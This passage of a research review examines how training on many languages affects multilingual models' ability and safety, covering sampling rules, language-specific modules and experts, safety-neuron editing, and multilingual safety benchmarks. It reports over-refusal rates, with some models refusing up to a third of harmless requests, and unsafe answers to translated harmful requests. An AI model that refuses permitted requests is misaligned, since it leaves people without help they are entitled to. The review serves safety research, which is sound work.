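With a budget of 1,000 billion tokens and a limit of four passes, an equal share for each of the three languages from before would be 333 billion. The smallest language has only 10 billion, so it gets 40 billion. That leaves 960 billion for the other two, or 480 billion each. The middle one reaches its limit at 360 billion, and the largest takes the remaining 600 billion. The shares are 60%, 36% and 4%, compared with 57%, 28% and 15% at τ = 3.3. The largest language keeps about the same amount, and most of the tokens cut from the smallest language's repeats go to the middle one.

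Chung and colleagues tested UniMax on models of up to 13 billion parameters, covering 101 languages. On TyDi QA, a set of questions written by native speakers, their smallest model scored 83.1 with UniMax, 82.8 with τ = 3.33 and 81.2 with the natural distribution. UniMax also scored highest on average at the larger sizes and in translation. In a shorter run, changing the limit made little difference, with scores of 82.2 for a limit of one pass, 81.5 for five and 81.8 for ten.

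The English result bears most directly on dilution. English made up 47.7% of training under the natural distribution and about 1% under UniMax, yet the largest model did only about 1% better on English questions with the natural distribution. The team credits transfer from other languages. They also fine-tuned every model on TyDi QA questions before testing it, which may have hidden some of the differences left by pretraining. The Gamayun developers measured perplexity directly and rejected UniMax because it substantially worsened results in their high-resource languages.

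UniMax has since become a common starting point for research. Longpre and colleagues used it to train the 420-language model on which their transfer scores are based. English made up 5% of the training text, and several dozen other languages made up about 1.4% each.

### Choosing shares by measured contribution

Both rules depend only on how much text a language has, not on how much that text helps other languages, although Spanish helps Portuguese more than Chinese does. *ShapleyLaw* takes this help into account when choosing the mixture. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players according to what each adds. Here the players are languages, and the winnings are the reduction in loss on a target language. To find what Japanese contributes to Chinese, for instance, one would train a model on every combination of the other languages, with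 and without Japanese, and average the improvements.

That would take 1,023 models for ten languages. The method instead estimates all the contributions during a single training run of a small model. At each step it checks, for example, whether the parameter update from Japanese text would also reduce loss in Chinese. In a test with seven languages, these estimates correlated at 0.94 with the exact values from 127 models. The method then weights each language's share by its contribution to a target language and adds the results to get the mixture's total support for that language. The law predicts loss from this total, the model size and the amount of text. The developer can then search for the shares with the lowest predicted loss.

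The team trained 243-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens using mixtures from several methods, and added up the loss over the ten languages.

| Mixture | English share | Total loss over ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| *ShapleyLaw* | 26.0% | 24.108 |
| Equal shares | 10.0% | 24.440 |
| Temperature, τ = 2 | 13.2% | 24.683 |
| Scaling law of Longpre and colleagues | 1.5% | 25.353 |
| Proportions of the FineWeb-2 web collection | 80.6% | 27.133 |

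The winning mixture gave large shares to English, Chinese, German and Japanese and the minimum of 1.5% each to French, Spanish and Malay. It had a modest advantage over equal shares, about 0.03 per language. The mixture closest to a natural distribution came last by a wide margin, although the natural distribution had looked best for English and the other large languages in the 400-language experiment. The two results are compatible because the total used to rank the mixtures counts Finnish as much as English, which puts a mixture that is four-fifths English at a disadvantage. The best rule therefore depends on which languages' losses the developer wants to reduce.

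The chosen mixture also depends on the test. When the team optimised for average accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, in five European languages, the method chose 95.7% English, 4% Croatian and almost nothing else. That mixture scored 35.6%, against 34.3% for equal shares and 35.5% for FineWeb-2 proportions. These scores are too close to rank the mixtures with confidence. The law's loss predictions were still within 2% for models of 3.2 billion parameters. But even Malay, the smallest of the ten languages, had 12 billion tokens, so the method remains untested on really small languages, where repetition is worst.

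### Sampling weights in alignment data

All of these experiments concern pretraining and measure ability. Foroutan and colleagues say they could not study the effect of later training stages. No published experiment appears to have varied the sampling temperature or the language weights in alignment data and measured refusal, over-refusal or values.

The closest match is *MiniLingua* (Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues, 2025), a one-billion-parameter model for 13 European languages. The paper compares three language distributions for supervised fine-tuning: the proportions of the original web data, those of the cleaned pretraining data, and equal shares, with examples repeated for languages that had too few. The team chose equal shares. They wanted a model that follows instructions well and tested it on tasks such as summarising, classifying and answering questions, so their choice is weak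 evidence about safety.

Work on multilingual safety has varied factors other than each language's share of the training data. *MPO* (2025), which trains a model's safety preferences in other languages to match those in its strongest language, tests the effect of the quality and quantity of preference data, and of matching to a weaker language instead. *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains* (2026) does adjust the shares as training proceeds, and with Google's Gemma 2 9B it ended up favouring mostly low-resource languages. But that training brings a model's internal representations of different languages closer together, and the tests cover skills such as recognising names and parts of speech rather than safety.

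The sampling rule only makes a difference when languages have sets of safety examples of different sizes, as they do when people write the examples in each language. If a developer instead translates one set into every language, each language gets an equal share at any temperature. Suppose a developer has 50,000 examples in English and 500 in Swahili. Sampling at τ = 3.3, with the same total number of training examples, would cut English to about 40,000 and show each Swahili example about 20 times. Losing a fifth of the English examples would probably have little effect on behaviour in English. Repeating the Swahili examples is a more obvious risk, because the model may memorise those particular requests instead of learning to refuse harmful ones in general.

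## Can separate or additional parameters stop languages competing?

A sampling rule divides a fixed training budget, so it mostly determines which languages the model learns less well. Developers can also reduce competition between languages by giving the model more parameters. They can reserve these for particular languages or let training determine how they are used. Reserving them may weaken safety, because refusal behaviour stored in parameters used only for English won't be available when someone writes in Bengali.

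### A private module for each language

In *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) gave each language its own small set of parameters. Their model, X-MOD, fills in masked words as XLM-R does, and processes text in 12 layers. In each layer, all languages share an attention mechanism, which combines each word's representation with those of the words around it, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each representation separately. X-MOD adds a small module for each language to every layer. A Swahili sentence goes through the shared parts of a layer, then the Swahili module, then the next layer.

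X-MOD's shared parts have 270 million parameters, and each language's modules add 7 million. A 60-language version therefore stores about 690 million parameters but uses only 277 million on any one sentence, so adding languages doesn't make it slower.

The team compared X-MOD with a model that has one set of modules for all languages, training both on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages. In one series they kept the length of training fixed, so each language got less text as more were added. In another they trained for longer, so that the original 13 languages kept all their examples. In both series, the fully shared model got worse as languages were added, while X-MOD held steady or improved slightly. With 60 languages, X-MOD averaged 73.5% on XNLI, compared with 72.5% for the shared model, and 62.8 against 58.8 on a test of recognising names. On the names test, Swahili scored 73.4 in X-MOD and 57.2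 in the shared model, while English scored almost the same in both (81.4 and 81.5).

The modules have to be there from the start. When Pfeiffer and colleagues added them to a shared model late in training, the results rose and fell with the shared model's. This method, at least, can't repair a model whose languages already compete for capacity. Adding a language to X-MOD works much better. The developer freezes the existing parameters and trains only a new module and vocabulary, so the languages already covered can't get worse. On XNLI, languages added this way did about as well as those present from the start.

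These results don't show that parameters have to be language-specific. The 60-language X-MOD stores about two and a half times as many parameters as the shared model it beat. Pfeiffer and colleagues matched the two on computation rather than parameter count, because a shared model with 690 million parameters would have needed more computation to run. Such a model might also have avoided the curse of multilinguality.

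### Separate models for groups of languages

Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, went further and used a separate full model for each group of languages. They made several copies of XGLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained on 30 languages, and trained each copy independently on its own group. They call the resulting set of models X-ELM. To process Hindi text, the system loads the copy whose group includes Hindi.

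Researchers divided 16 languages into 4, 8 or 16 groups by similarity in grammar and other features, and trained a separate copy of a model on each group. They compared these with a single model trained on all 16 languages, using 10.5 billion tokens in total for each setup. Eight copies with two languages each worked best for every language except Swahili, which the method had paired with Vietnamese, a distant language. Their average perplexity was 12.19, compared with 12.97 for the single model. Perplexity fell for all 16 languages, most for Hindi (from 14.28 to 11.25) and least for English (from 12.88 to 12.78).

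Every language except Swahili did worse with its own copy of the model than when it shared one with a partner language, and some did worse than in the single shared model. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that closely related languages help each other. The gains in perplexity only partly carried over to tasks. With twice as much training, the paired copies beat the single model by 1.7 points at choosing the right ending for a story and by 1.4 points at spotting paraphrases, but they scored 44.2% on XNLI against the single model's 44.3%.

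X-ELM adds a new language by copying a related model and training the copy further. A copy of the Turkish model trained on Turkish and Azerbaijani reached a perplexity of 32.7 in Azerbaijani. A single model trained on four new languages at once reached a worse 65.7, and its perplexity in languages left out of that extra training worsened by an average of 1.91 points. The existing X-ELM models didn't change, because the extra training updated only the copy.

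Eight copies store 13.6 billion parameters in total, and a developer would have to align each one, because refusals taught to one copy after the split don't transfer to the others. The developer could align the original model before copying it, but the copies' later training might then weaken the refusals. Blevins and colleagues measured only ability, so their results don't show which option works better.

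### Experts that divide the work themselves

X-MOD and X-ELM both require someone to decide which languages share parameters. In a mixture of experts, training determines this instead. The model replaces the feed-forward network in a layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router that picks one or a few of them for each token. The router is trained with the rest of the model, and related languages can end up sharing an expert.

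In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained 64 configurations, combining four model sizes (using 93 to 590 million parameters for each token), four numbers of experts (1 to 32) and four sets of languages (English alone to 200 languages). They used a sampling temperature of about 3.3, which was also the higher of the two settings in Foroutan and colleagues' 400-language experiment.

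The measure of dilution is the increase in loss from the 12-language model to the 200-language model, on 12 languages that appear in both, at points where those languages had received equal amounts of text. The table gives the average increase and the corresponding change in perplexity.

| Experts per layer | Increase in loss, 12 to 200 languages | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0796 | 8.3% |
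| 4 | 0.0648 | 6.7% |
| 16 | 0.0321 | 3.3% |
| 32 | 0.0135 | 1.4% |

With 32 experts, the penalty was 83% smaller than with one. Repeating the comparison at one model size with different random starting points gave reductions of 84%, 83% and 66%. Other choices of the 12 languages gave reductions of 77% to 93%. The effect was weaker on text from outside the training collection, where 32 experts cut the penalty by 20% to 62%, depending on the test set and model size. Results for task accuracy were less consistent. On a grammar test, extra experts helped more with 200 languages than with 12, but on two common-sense reasoning tests they helped less with 200.

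The penalty also depends on how long training lasts. In the largest models, the 12 languages at first did better when trained alongside 188 others and fell behind only later. With 32 experts, this reversal took about 2.7 times as much compute.

As with X-MOD, the better model is also the bigger one. The largest model in the study stores 21 billion parameters and uses 1.15 billion of them for each token. The experiment shows that additional parameters reduce dilution even when nobody assigns them to particular languages. It can't separate the benefit of having different parameters handle different inputs from the benefit of extra capacity.

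### When the average recovers but most languages don't

A developer who adds languages can compensate by training longer. Dag and colleagues worked out how much longer a 32-expert model must train when it goes from 50 languages to 200.

| Goal for the original 50 languages | Training compute, compared with the 50-language model |
|---|---|
| Each keeps the same amount of text | × 1.75 |
| Their average loss returns to its old level | × 1.92 |
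| Every one of them is at least as good as before | × 2.32 |

At 1.92 times the compute, the average returns to its earlier level, but only 18 of the 50 languages (36%) are as good as before or better. Large gains in a few languages can offset small losses in many. For instance, if 18 languages each improved by 0.032 and 32 each got worse by 0.018, the average wouldn't change. Keeping all 50 languages from getting worse takes about a fifth more compute than restoring the average, though a more efficient way to do it may exist.

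These increases are well below the 3.8-fold increase that Longpre and colleagues' scaling law predicts when the number of languages quadruples. That law assumes equal amounts of text in every language, but most of the languages added here are small and make up small shares of the text.

An average unsafe-answer rate could hide losses in the same way, but the team didn't test any of these models for safety.

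### Moving safety from one model to another

If languages have separate models, a developer may still be able to copy safety from one to another. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, tried this with the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. For each of four languages (Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu), they fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions. They fine-tuned another copy on about 2,000 English safety examples. Because all the copies come from the same base model, a layer from one still works inside another.

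The method chooses between the safety copy and the language copy layer by layer. It measures how far each layer has moved from the base model in each copy, as a share of that copy's total change. If the share is clearly larger in one copy, the merged model takes the layer from that copy. If the two shares are nearly equal, the method averages the two versions. For Korean, the middle layers had changed most in the safety copy, and the first and last layers had changed most in the language copy. The pattern was less clear for Bengali and Swahili.

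The table shows the Llama results, averaged over the languages tested. Lower is better for unsafe answers, and higher is better for the rest.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Unsafe answers | Knowledge | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language copy | 53.9% | 35.3 | 56.3 | 48.8 |
| English safety copy | 24.2% | 34.6 | 54.2 | 48.7 |
| One copy trained on both kinds of data | 38.7% | 35.2 | 55.5 | 46.6 |
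| Merged by layer | 31.4% | 36.0 | 56.2 | 50.2 |

Merging cut the language copies' unsafe-answer rate from 53.9% to 31.4% without loss of skill, and did better than training one copy on both kinds of data. However, the English safety copy was safer still, and only one or two points weaker on the general tests. The language training itself hadn't achieved much, since the base model beat the language copies on both knowledge and arithmetic. The base model also gave unsafe answers to 46.0% of the requests, so about a third of the improvement from merging only undid damage from the language training. The rest made the model safer than the base model.

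Merging did not make Qwen3 safer in Swahili. The base model answered 72.9% of harmful requests unsafely, the English safety copy 75.8% and the merged model 74.3%. The English training had not improved safety in Swahili, so there was no improvement for merging to transfer.

The Swahili figures are rough. The model that judged these answers agreed with human annotators on only 64% of a sample of 50. A second judge agreed on 70%, and put the base Llama model's unsafe rate in Swahili at 14.7%, compared with 55.9% from the first. Shin and Hwang also give no English results for the language copies or the merged models, so we can't tell from their experiment whether English became less safe.

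### Adjusting a language's own parameters

A developer can also leave the model whole and change only the parameters that matter most for one language. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, did this with attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention part. To find the important heads for Bengali, they gave the model simple tasks in Bengali, such as naming a country's capital, with scrambled examples in the prompt. They then restored the normal activity of one head at a time and measured how much closer the model came to the right answer.

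To find which changes to those heads make the model more harmful, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy to give harmful answers and recorded how its parameters differed from the original's. To make the original safer, they then shifted its parameters in the opposite direction, but only in the selected heads. This changed about 3% of all parameters and barely affected scores on general knowledge tests.

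The paper also describes a version that edits the same heads for every language, choosing those that rank highly in at least three-quarters of the languages. Language-specific and shared parameters can therefore be compared directly. The table averages the published unsafe-answer rates on the XSafety benchmark over four models with up to 8 billion parameters each.

| Languages | Before editing | Each language's own heads | Common heads |
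|---|---|---|---|
| English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish | 8.1% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Bulgarian, Hindi, Thai, Arabic | 8.5% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Bengali, Telugu, Tamil | 7.1% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

Choosing heads separately for each language worked slightly better than using common heads in languages with more text, but slightly worse in the three low-resource languages. The gaps are about one percentage point or less and vary from model to model, so neither choice has a clear advantage. The pattern may be because the tasks used to find the heads work less well in languages the model handles poorly. Banerjee and colleagues mention limited data as a source of imprecision.

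Later work has mostly focused on shared parameters. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for "safety neurons", single rows or columns of the attention parameters that affect the model's responses to harmful requests much more than its responses to ordinary ones. They then trained only the neurons that play this role in English, about 0.5% of the model, on 802 harmful English prompts with refusals and their translations.

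Training only the shared safety neurons cut Llama 3.1 8B's average unsafe rate on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, from 31.5% to 2.2%. Training the whole model cut it to 3.8%, and training the same number of randomly chosen neurons cut it to 13.1%. The translated training examples also mattered. With English examples alone, the rate fell to 11.0% in Llama but rose from 10.9% to 23.5% in Gemma 2 9B. When the team left Bengali out of the training data, Llama's unsafe rate in Bengali still fell from about 70% to about 15%, so training parameters that matter for refusal in English can also improve refusal in a held-out language. However, Zhang, Xie and colleagues didn't train each language's own safety neurons for comparison, so the result doesn't show that shared parameters work better than language-specific ones.

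Studies of models that process images as well as text have similar findings. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that safety neurons identified in Chinese or German also reduced unsafe answers in other languages, sometimes more than those languages' own safety neurons did. But the model relied more on language-specific neurons when the danger was mainly in the image. *One Anchor for All* (2026) found that neurons shared across languages contributed more to safety than those specific to one. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) also uses English as the reference. Its method calculates a small change to the parameters, with no further training, that makes harmful requests in low-resource languages produce the same internal patterns as their English equivalents.

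### Do private parameters cut a language off from safety?

The methods that make low-resource languages safer mostly work by connecting them to English, while X-MOD and X-ELM protect languages by keeping some or all of their parameters separate. These approaches may conflict, depending largely on which parameters alignment training changes.

X-MOD offers a way around this problem. To teach the model a task, Pfeiffer and colleagues froze the language modules and trained the shared parameters on English examples. They then swapped the English modules for those of another language, such as Swahili, and tested the model in that language. The XNLI scores given earlier come from this procedure. X-MOD scored 66.9% in Swahili and the fully shared model scored 62.1%, so separate modules didn't stop a task taught in English from carrying over to Swahili. A developer could try to teach refusal in the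 same way, but refusal is harder to carry over than XNLI because the model has to write an answer in the new language as well as recognise the kind of request.

Developers don't choose which experts in a mixture-of-experts model store the refusals learned in alignment training. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that experts specialise by language mainly in the first and last layers, while languages share experts in the middle layers. It also found signs that what a model learns in one language carries over better to another when both use the same middle-layer experts. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern, and improved results in several languages by steering them towards the middle-layer experts that a dominant language in their family uses. Both studies concern ability, but if safety follows the same pattern, a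 model could recognise a harmful request with shared experts and then depend on language-specific ones to write the refusal.

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found some evidence of this in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the main Indian languages. The model has 128 experts in nearly every layer and routes each token to six of them. For each language and layer, the authors listed the ten experts whose use was most closely linked to whether a prompt was harmful. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number of different experts on either. For example, two lists with six experts in common score 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43.

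That was the average overlap between English and five Indian languages in the middle of the network. In the last layer it was 0.03, no higher than chance. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model, showed the same drop in overlap. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

Kompella and Mahajan call this split a candidate explanation for the safety gap. The split correlates with the gap, but they didn't test whether routing Hindi through the experts that English uses would produce more refusals. They also found that an expert in Sarvam-30B's last layer, which processes every token in every language, contributes to refusals, so at least part of the mechanism is common to all the languages.

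No published experiment appears to have tested the conflict directly. A direct test would compare a model with private modules to a fully shared one, both trained on the same languages and aligned on the same English safety examples. The developer would align the modular model twice, once with the English modules frozen and once with them trainable. If private parameters do keep safety training from reaching other languages, the version with trainable English modules should give more unsafe answers in those languages than the version with frozen ones.

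## Do models that cover more languages behave less safely?

The research on sampling rules and separate parameters mostly measured ability. Safety tests of finished models now cover dozens of languages, so they can show whether models that learned many languages refuse less reliably than models that learned few. In the largest such comparison, language coverage doesn't predict safety. This result can't rule out dilution, because the models also differ in many other ways.

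### A matched test in 60 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues used their template method to build both training data and a test set, which they named MSafeTemp. The main test starts from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, and covers 60 languages. Each request has three templates in every language, one translated directly and two paraphrased. They fill each template with up to five sets of harmful words, which gives up to 15 versions of a request per language and about 174,000 harmful prompts in total.

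The extra versions matter because a small change in wording can change the answer. Apertus-70B, a Swiss open model, gave unsafe answers to 12% of the templates when the team counted only the first version of each. When they counted all the versions, it gave at least one unsafe answer for 30% of the templates.

The over-refusal rate covers only the matching harmless prompts that a model could safely answer in full. It excludes prompts where a complete answer would still reveal something dangerous, because refusing those is not clearly a mistake.

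Fifteen people with experience in AI safety or content moderation checked samples of the prompts. They rated them 4.43 out of 5 on average for natural wording and 4.46 for cultural fit, and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels. They covered only English, Chinese and nine European languages, so nobody checked the prompts in Bengali, Swahili or Yoruba, where machine translation is more likely to make mistakes.

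GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an OpenAI model for applying safety policies, marked the answers. To check how much the results depended on this judge, the team had two of Meta's models re-mark a sample. On harmful requests, Llama-3.3-70B gave the same verdict as the main judge 74% of the time. Most disagreements were over answers that the main judge marked unsafe and Llama did not. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.59 in English and 0.42 in low-resource languages. The exact rates therefore depend on how strict the judge is, and they are less certain in low-resource languages.

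This check mostly confirmed the gap between English and other languages. For Apertus-8B on HarmBench, the unsafe-answer rate was 4.1 percentage points higher in translation according to the main judge, 3.5 points higher according to Llama-3.3-70B, and 1.6 points lower according to Llama Guard 4. On a second test set, described below, the gap was about six points with all three judges. The check didn't include Olmo, the model with the widest gap on HarmBench.

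### Which models are less safe outside English?

The table gives the HarmBench results for eight open models. The English templates are the fairest baseline for the translated prompts, because both went through the same rewriting. Each model was tested on only 200 prompts in the original English wording, so those figures are rough. For Apertus-70B, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0% to 12.5%.

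| Model | Unsafe, original English | Unsafe, English templates | Unsafe, translated | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 4.6% |
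| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 20.9% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 15.2% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 33.0% | 25.1% |

Olmo and the first two Apertus models are less safe when requests are translated, while Llama and Gemma are safer. Qwen barely changes, and it gives few unsafe answers and rarely refuses harmless requests. But for 42% of the requests it refused in the original English, Qwen gave an unsafe answer to at least one of the roughly 870 versions across all the languages. For Olmo, Llama and Apertus-70B, the figure was 100%.

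The over-refusal columns help to explain the gaps. Outside English, Olmo answers more harmful requests but also refuses fewer harmless ones, as if it had become readier to answer anything. Llama does the reverse. A model could change in this way without getting any worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A standard measure from signal detection theory separates the two:

separation = z(share of harmful requests not answered unsafely) − z(share of harmless requests refused).

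Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and a higher result means the model treats the two kinds of request more differently. By this measure, Olmo falls from 4.1 in English to 2.8 in translation, and Llama from 3.9 to 3.0. Qwen stays at 4.5, and Apertus-70B goes from 2.6 to 2.7. So Olmo becomes more likely to answer and worse at telling the requests apart, while Apertus-70B only becomes more likely to answer. These estimates are rough because they combine many languages and count a garbled answer to a harmful request as a success.

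The second test set starts from 500 requests in WildGuardMix, another English collection, and covers 44 languages. Nearly all of these requests hide their purpose, often behind role play or fiction, whereas HarmBench requests are direct. The unsafe-answer rate for Olmo rose from 4.1% on the English templates to 10.7% on the translations, and the rate for Apertus-70B rose from 4.3% to 14.2%. Llama's rate fell from 11.9% to 5.6%. Gemma's rose from 1.6% to 3.2%, although it had fallen on HarmBench, so whether a model is less safe outside English can depend on the kind of request.

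### Does language coverage predict the gap?

Apertus and Olmo are useful to compare because their developers publish the training data as well as the models. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, develop Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first versions were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and that about 40% of that text was not English. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is mainly an English model.

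Comparing Apertus-70B with Olmo gives mixed evidence on whether learning many languages helps safety carry over to them. Apertus-70B, which covers more languages, has a smaller gap than Olmo on HarmBench (7.7 percentage points against 13.5) but a larger one on WildGuardMix (9.9 against 6.6).

Dilution would instead show up in English, where Apertus should be less safe than Olmo. The first Apertus models were, giving unsafe answers to 5.3% and 6.8% of harmful requests on the English templates, compared with 0.2% for Olmo. But Apertus-v1.5-8B, which builds on the first 8-billion-parameter model and so inherits its languages, gave unsafe answers to only 0.3%. A model that has learned more than 1,000 languages can therefore refuse harmful English requests about as reliably as a mainly English one. Apertus-v1.5-8B does so partly by refusing more requests of every kind, including a third of the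 harmless English ones.

Training changed a great deal between the two versions. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first models, describes preference training for standard topics and for controversial ones. For the newer model, Xu and colleagues continued pretraining on about 4 trillion tokens of text, images and audio. They then used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and DPO. Finally, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to follow a published charter of principles.

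The model had already changed before this longer alignment training began, so the training may not explain the improvement. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested the pretrained versions. The older one gave unsafe answers to about 14% of HarmBench requests across languages and refused under 2% of harmless requests. The newer one gave unsafe answers to about 2% and refused about 34% of the harmless requests, although 10% to 35% of its replies were unusable. The extra pretraining seems to have made the model much more likely to refuse. The number of languages can't explain the improvement, because the newer model had already learned all the languages of the older one.

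Apertus-v1.5-8B, whose developers set out to cover as many languages as possible, also shows that pretraining on a language isn't enough to make a model refuse harmful requests in it. Its unsafe-answer rate averages 1.9% but reaches 15.5% in Yoruba, 11.1% in Hausa and 9.0% in Zulu. The Hausa rate rose to 38.6% when the harmful words named local people, groups or events. The model refused 3.1% of harmless requests in Yoruba, 0.0% in Hausa and 0.6% in Zulu, compared with 33.0% in English. It seldom refuses anything in the three languages, so this is a case of non-transfer.

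The amount of text available in a language also poorly predicts how safely a model answers in it. Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of requests in Dutch but 14.5% in Japanese, almost as many as in Yoruba (16.0%). Apertus-70B gave unsafe answers more often in Hungarian (24.0%) and Polish (19.5%) than in Zulu (7.1%). The Zulu figure may be low because the model writes Zulu badly and the team did not remove garbled HarmBench answers before scoring.

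At least three other differences between the models could account for the results:

- **Alignment data.** Developers choose how many safety examples to use, which languages they are in and how cautious the answers should be. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that this matters more than size. Fine-tuning on their own multilingual examples also reduced unsafe answers sharply in several models without changing which languages those models had learned in pretraining.
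- **Size.** A larger model has more capacity, but its effect here is inconsistent. Apertus-70B was safer than Apertus-8B in English and less safe in translation. Olmo-3-7B gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of requests on average across languages, more than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo.
- **Developer.** Each company or institute has its own filters, training methods and idea of what a model should refuse. With only one or two models from most developers, we can't separate these choices from language coverage.

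The three researchers who wrote the test also worked on Apertus 1.5, so they are not independent of its developer. But their results do not favour Apertus. The first two Apertus models did poorly outside English, and the newer one has the second-highest over-refusal rate in the table.

### What do tests in African languages add?

African languages are a hard case because most have little text online and few safety examples. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten of them, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba. A model wrote realistic situations set in the countries where people speak these languages, and local annotators checked them. Each situation was the basis for two harmful and two harmless requests. Three native speakers labelled every request, and reviewers corrected the translations.

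Unlike MSafeTemp, the study also scored how well the models wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol judged this separately from how safely they handled requests. The table shows some of the scores out of 100, where higher is better. To score well on safety, a model had to answer harmless requests suitably as well as refuse harmful ones.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Writing, African languages | Writing, English |
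|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The two closed models, from OpenAI and Google, have much smaller safety gaps than the open ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scores only about two points lower outside English. This is good evidence that a model can be nearly as safe in these ten languages as in English, but OpenAI hasn't published its training methods, so we can't tell how it achieved this.

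On MSafeTemp, GPT-OSS-20B seemed almost perfectly safe in African languages, giving unsafe answers 0.5% of the time in Hausa and 1.5% in Yoruba. In the African study, its writing scored 6.4 out of 100, and its handling of safety scored less than half the maximum. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but the contrast suggests that many of its "safe" answers on MSafeTemp were poor text or needless refusals. Azime and colleagues call poor text that is counted as safe "incidental non-assistance", and they often found it in African languages.

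Recognising a harmful request is also easier than answering it well. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a Qwen model adapted to African languages, was the best open model at labelling requests as safe or unsafe, with an F1 score of 90.6% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). When it had to answer the same kinds of request, its safety score was only 55.1.

The smaller AfriqueQwen model comes closest to showing dilution. Compared with Qwen3.5 4B, its safety score is 14.6 points higher in African languages and 8.0 points lower in English. Its English writing is slightly better, so a general loss of English ability doesn't explain the drop. But AfriqueQwen also had different instruction training, which may have replaced or weakened Qwen's original safety training. The lower English score could come from this change in training rather than from the added languages.

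Weak evidence from an earlier test suggests a far larger gap in one of Google's models. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and between 35% and 55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The test had only 14 requests per language, so a single answer moved the rate by about seven percentage points. Its scoring relied mainly on English phrases such as "I cannot" to detect refusals, so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. Faruna also put the African-language requests in cultural or historical settings but asked the English ones directly, which makes the effect of language hard to separate from the effect of framing.

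### The experiment that would test for dilution

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and named several causes of weaker safety in low-resource languages, including uneven pretraining coverage, a shortage of preference data written in those languages, and poor transfer of what models learn about safety. These causes explain why safety behaviour fails to carry over to those languages. None of the studies described so far changes only the number of pretraining languages to test whether adding more dilutes safety.

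Such an experiment would start with several models of the same size, trained on perhaps 1, 25, 100 and 400 languages. The English text would be the same for all of them, so that a loss of English data couldn't explain the result. The models that Foroutan and colleagues trained on English and 25 to 400 other languages nearly fit this design, but they don't include an English-only model. Researchers would then give every model the same alignment training, using English examples of refusals and helpful answers, and repeat that training from several random starting points.

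Researchers would test each model in English for unsafe answers, over-refusal and coherence. If the models with more languages gave more unsafe answers and refused no fewer harmless requests, that would be clear evidence of dilution, because they would have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If unsafe answers rose while over-refusal fell, the models might only have become more likely to answer any request. Separate tests in the added languages would measure how far safety behaviour fails to transfer from English. A second series of models, trained on a fixed total amount of text, would show how much more harm comes from reducing English's share.

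The test would need many more requests than HarmBench provides. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 2% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,100 unrelated requests per model. Fewer would be enough if the models tended to fail on the same requests. Versions of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so 15 versions of each of 200 requests provide less information than 3,000 unrelated requests.

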